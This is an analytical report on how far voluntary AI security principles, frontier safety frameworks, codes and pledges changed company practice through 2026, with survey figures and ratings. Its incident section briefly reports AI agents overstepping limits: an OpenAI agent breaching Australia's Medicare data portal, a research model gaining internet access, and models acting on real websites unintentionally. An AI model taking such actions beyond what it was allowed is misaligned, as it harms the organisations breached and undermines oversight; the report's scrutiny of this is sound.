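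Responsible Care had principles and a membership list but no penalties, and its effect on pollution was disappointing. Penalties alone are not enough either. Two-fifths of device makers had a disclosure policy in 2025, which is about the share expected from the trend before the law. Enforcement seems to matter most for details firms would otherwise omit, such as timelines in disclosure policies.

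It is much less certain that any of the security schemes reduced successful attacks, but the UK now has a chance to find out. CyberSmart's *2026 Mid-Year Cyber Review* (2026) describes the Cyber Resilience Pledge, launched in April 2026, whose signatories promise to require Cyber Essentials across their supply chains. Many suppliers will then get the certificate because a customer insists, rather than because they are unusually careful. Comparing suppliers' incidents before and after certification would therefore be more informative, provided signatories have records of the earlier incidents.

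## What voluntary AI principles have changed in security practice

By late 2026, voluntary commitments had probably led more AI developers to publish safety documents, but there was far less evidence that the commitments had improved security. Most businesses using or considering AI reported having no security practices for it. How an AI company protects its models is much harder to check than whether a device maker has a vulnerability disclosure policy, which anyone can look up. The evidence on AI principles therefore combines what companies say about themselves, what they publish and the little that outsiders can check.

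### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies signed later. The commitments include testing models for dangerous abilities, rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and protecting unreleased model weights. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

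*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to its weights to relevant staff. Two researchers scored all 16 companies on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, and the full team settled the rest. Two people guessing would have agreed about half the time, so 76% is only moderate agreement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

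The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, which had three indicators: security practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on staff access. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two indicators each, which leaves one each for Google and Amazon. That makes 8 out of a possible 48, or 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but the companies' scores fit the lower figure.)

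Some high scores mean little. The average for marking AI-generated images and sound was 92%, partly because companies whose models produce neither passed automatically.

### What a company's silence shows

A company with excellent protection for its model weights could score zero because it keeps the details secret to avoid helping thieves. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish what they did. The 17% therefore measures disclosure, and actual protection could be much higher.

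For other commitments, a lack of public disclosure is stronger evidence that a company has not acted. A company that pays outsiders to report vulnerabilities has good reason to advertise the offer, since nobody can respond to a reward they have not heard of. Eight companies scored zero on this commitment, where the average was 34%, and most of those eight probably had no suitable programme.

Each of the three indicators on model weights was met by at least one company, so companies can evidently also say something about their protection without showing attackers how to defeat it. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed an insider risk programme, though no other company did.

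The study cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, because nobody scored the same companies before July 2023. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices suited the commitments better, which would be the same selection problem that affects security certificates. As a partial remedy, they propose that companies report after six months on what they did to meet each commitment and whether they did anything differently because of it.

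Companies can also describe their own practices through a reporting scheme that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs for the G7's Hiroshima code. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) summarises reports from 20 organisations. Companies answer the same questions, which helps buyers compare them, but a company's own description of its access controls doesn't prove that the controls work as described.

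### Safety frameworks after the Seoul summit

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage severe risks from their most advanced models. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits set in advance. Twenty companies eventually signed these commitments.

It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework, and twelve had done so by late 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories that had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories.

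Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the contents of the 12 documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have improved a great deal without developing new practices.

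The researchers deliberately chose demanding criteria, and a young industry was bound to score badly on them. They disclose that they work for SaferAI, a non-profit that helped write the framework of G42, the third-placed company. Their rankings depend heavily on the decision to grade only the frameworks. They gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas another rater, AI Lab Watch, considered a wider range of evidence and gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

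Companies lost marks for vague wording. For example, a statement that a company "may consider" pausing development scores lower than a statement that it will pause. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, so those seven give outsiders little reason to expect that anyone inside the company checks whether it keeps its promises.

A company can also rewrite its own framework. xAI's draft framework set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests. The final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds. Stelling and colleagues do not establish why xAI removed them. They also note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, although it had promised to share such results.

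### Which attackers a company plans to stop

A promise to protect model weights is hard to judge unless it specifies the kind of attacker it covers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a company at each level could probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
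|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

A company at SL3 could expect to stop a ransomware gang, but not a major intelligence agency determined to steal its model. RAND expected the top security level to require years of further work.

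Some companies have used this scale or something like it. In its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended SL2 for models that could give significant help with cyberattacks and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These were targets and did not show which level the company had achieved. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it listed the types of attacker it aimed to stop, which included criminal groups and most insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or state hackers who singled out the company.

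Statements like these are much more useful than a promise of "robust" security, because a customer who worries about foreign intelligence agencies can see that the protection is not designed to stop them. But no leading developer seems to have published an independent assessment of the security level it has reached.

### The security chapter of the EU's code

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers of general-purpose models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing "systemic risk".

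Under this chapter, a developer sets a security goal that states which attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. The developer then adopts measures to meet the goal, such as tracking every stored copy of the weights and restricting who can reach them. It can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. A developer whose model is less capable than one that anyone can already download does not need this protection, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

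The minimum goal is close to RAND's SL3, at least in the types of attacker it covers. Under the code, developers largely decide for themselves whether to plan for hostile states as well, so two developers with equally dangerous models could choose different goals.

The code also solves part of the disclosure problem. Signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator can read details that a company would not want thieves to see. The public still has to trust the regulator to read them carefully.

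California's SB 53 went further by requiring large developers of frontier models to publish a framework. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law could also encourage companies to make fewer or vaguer commitments, since that would leave them less to violate.

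### The 2026 ratings and weaker pledges

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven experts reviewed evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

These grades reveal little about security. The institute could not assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it, so it looked instead at how companies assess the cyber risks their models create. A company could test thoroughly whether its model helps hackers while leaving its own servers poorly guarded. The grades also cover matters unrelated to security, including whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit developing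 superintelligence for now.

The ratings are more informative about how long voluntary promises last. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach dangerous limits. Some now make pausing depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a lasting replacement.

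A company can have a good reason to revise a pledge, such as discovering that a test measures the wrong thing. Outsiders can judge the reason only if the company publishes it alongside the change. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had not always done so.

### Ordinary firms that use AI

Most organisations affected by AI security principles do not build advanced models. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) provides the best recent figures for the UK, from a representative sample of 2,112 businesses interviewed between August and December 2025. About 31% were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. This group gave the following answers about security practices for AI:

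| Security practices to manage risks from AI | Share of businesses using, adopting or considering AI |
|---|---|
| Already in place | 24% |
| Planned within 12 months | 38% |
| No plans | 31% |

About 7% of all UK businesses have security practices for AI (24% of 31%). The 31% includes firms that have not started to use AI and may not need protection yet. Only 21% of businesses had adopted any AI tools, but even if every firm with security practices for AI was among them, about two-thirds of AI users would have no such practices.

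At least 69% of the group therefore had no such practices yet, compared with 47% in the survey cited in the UK's 2024 consultation. That survey was smaller, though, and may have reached a different mix of firms. The answers are also self-reported, and "practices or processes" could mean anything from regular testing to a rule against pasting customers' details into a chatbot.

The official figures on monitoring cover computer systems in general. In total, 48% of businesses, and 91% of large ones, either used security monitoring tools or monitored what users did. Firms that do neither are unlikely to be checking their AI systems for poisoning, and even those that do both may never look at the model's outputs. No representative survey seems to show how many firms monitor the AI they have deployed.

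There also seem to be no official figures on how many ordinary firms know of the UK's AI security code or NIST's AI framework, but awareness of a related code suggests that few do. When interviewers named the government's Software Security Code of Practice, only 22% of businesses recognised it. Among companies that sell software security services, 81% did, according to DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026). A survey of security specialists is therefore a poor guide to awareness among their potential customers.

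A firm may know what security features to ask for and still buy software without them. A medium-sized retailer or wholesaler told DSIT's researchers that it had recently adopted a customer database that did not support multi-factor authentication. The interviewee had raised the problem during the installation, but the firm went ahead. In the same survey, 38% of businesses said security was not a major concern when they bought software because they bought from established companies. If they buy AI the same way, its security will depend mostly on what those suppliers do.

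### Has anyone adopted EN 304 223?

The best evidence that firms use the ETSI standard comes from companies that sell AI security. DSIT's contractor surveyed 50 of these companies in the UK, a little under half of the market. Of those surveyed, 92% had heard of the UK's AI security code and 86% had heard of the ETSI standard. About half said they referred to each when creating or selling services, though only 14% referred to the standard when talking to clients.

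These figures are high for such new documents, but some respondents may have meant the earlier Technical Specification, because the survey began on 26 November 2025, 12 days before ETSI adopted EN 304 223. Providers also chose whether to take part, and those interested in standards may have been more willing.

Referring to a standard is also much easier than meeting it. A consultant can refer to EN 304 223 just by borrowing one of its headings for a sales presentation. No company seems to have announced that one of its AI systems conforms to the standard, though firms may be following it without saying so, or waiting for ETSI to finish its guidance on assessment.

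The providers who knew of the code or the standard expected it to have only a moderate influence on their own work. They rated that influence 6.1 out of 10 on average, and the most common score was 5. Many providers said the documents reinforced what they already did, even among those that expected a strong influence.

Client demand was also weakest where the standard has few requirements. Providers rated clients' interest at 7.2 out of 10 for secure development but 6.2 for the later stages, which include monitoring. When asked what would encourage them to offer more services, 70% of providers mentioned greater client demand and 51% mentioned legislation.

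### What companies changed after the incidents of 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". As with Anthropic's false police tip, the affected organisation was among the last to know. EN 304 223 sets no deadline for warning affected organisations, so a three-month delay would not by itself have breached the standard.

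Anthropic was itself the target in October. Researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents had entered the company's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. Anthropic said the intruders had not reached model weights, source code or conversations, and accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking its bug bounty rules. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

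Anthropic passed this test if judged only by the White House commitment on model weights, but its customers might reasonably judge it differently. The intrusion came through a supplier's software, which is an old problem that general security standards address at least as well as AI principles do.

Both companies changed their practices during the year, and the events before each change suggest what drove it:

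| Change | What came before it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI removed live internet access from its frontier training | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations | Its models had taken unintended actions on real websites |
| Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models in June | The US Commerce Department ordered it |
| Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | The company's own decision, by its account |

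Both companies restricted internet access only after an incident, although the UK's code had told developers since January 2025 to give AI systems only the permissions they need. That principle may have helped them choose a remedy, but it was not enough to prevent the incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company also built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

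Government pressure produced the fastest change. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release. The department restored access on 1 July. This shows that a government can make a company act quickly, but not that the order improved safety.

Anthropic's delay in training is the change most likely to have come from principle. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted the decision. But the decision followed a year of incidents and government action, and outsiders cannot tell how much these influenced the company.

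No one has publicly linked a specific change to the Medicare breach or the Cathedral intrusion. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, so it had at least become more open about such incidents. Disclosure several months later helps researchers, but the owner of a breached system needs to know within hours or days.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate".

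The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports the objection that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. If a signatory took three months to report a breach like the one in the Medicare case, it would not have missed any deadline in the text. Deadlines are not a new idea, since the US government's draft contract terms included one of 72 hours.

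Supporters could reply that stricter terms would have attracted fewer signatures, and that a later agreement can add a deadline. Later agreements have added deadlines to security principles before, though it often took years. Journalists and governments can also cite the promise to share warnings when a signatory fails to share one.

### Did the principles follow practice or lead it?

Sceptics argue that companies sign principles that describe what they already do. The Seoul commitments partly support this view. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks before the summit opened, so the promise to publish one required little new work from them. Comments from AI security providers in DSIT's survey also give this view some support.

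But the other nine companies that Stelling and colleagues graded published their frameworks after the summit. The commitment probably pushed at least some of them to write down how they would manage severe risks, although customers or investors might have eventually asked for the same thing. The later frameworks are mostly weaker, with a median score of 16%, compared with 34%, 33% and 20% for the three early ones.

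A more favourable view is that voluntary principles matter mainly because they shape later standards and laws. The UK government wrote its code for that purpose, and the code became a European Standard within a year. In the same document, ministers promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI, building on the commitments made at Seoul and at the earlier Bletchley summit. That government has since left office. California's law is better evidence, because it requires a type of document that companies had invented for themselves.

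The international record is less encouraging. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules in jurisdictions that matter to AI governance but have no frontier developer. Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of four areas, which were assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses, and reporting incidents. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions required developers to have their models evaluated. Governments have largely agreed on which subjects to cover, which the voluntary principles may have helped with, but most have not yet made the work mandatory.

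Voluntary principles can also delay binding rules. In July 2026, CREST, an industry body for cybersecurity firms, launched a charter on its members' own use of AI. The 73 founding signatories make up 10% of its members (Poireault, 2026, *New AI Security Charter Backed by Over 70 Cyber Firms*). CREST hopes the charter will make regulation "less necessary". Its chief executive, Nick Benson, also wants to move quickly to standards that outsiders can assess. These aims could conflict, because a government that accepts the charter as sufficient has less reason to require those assessments.
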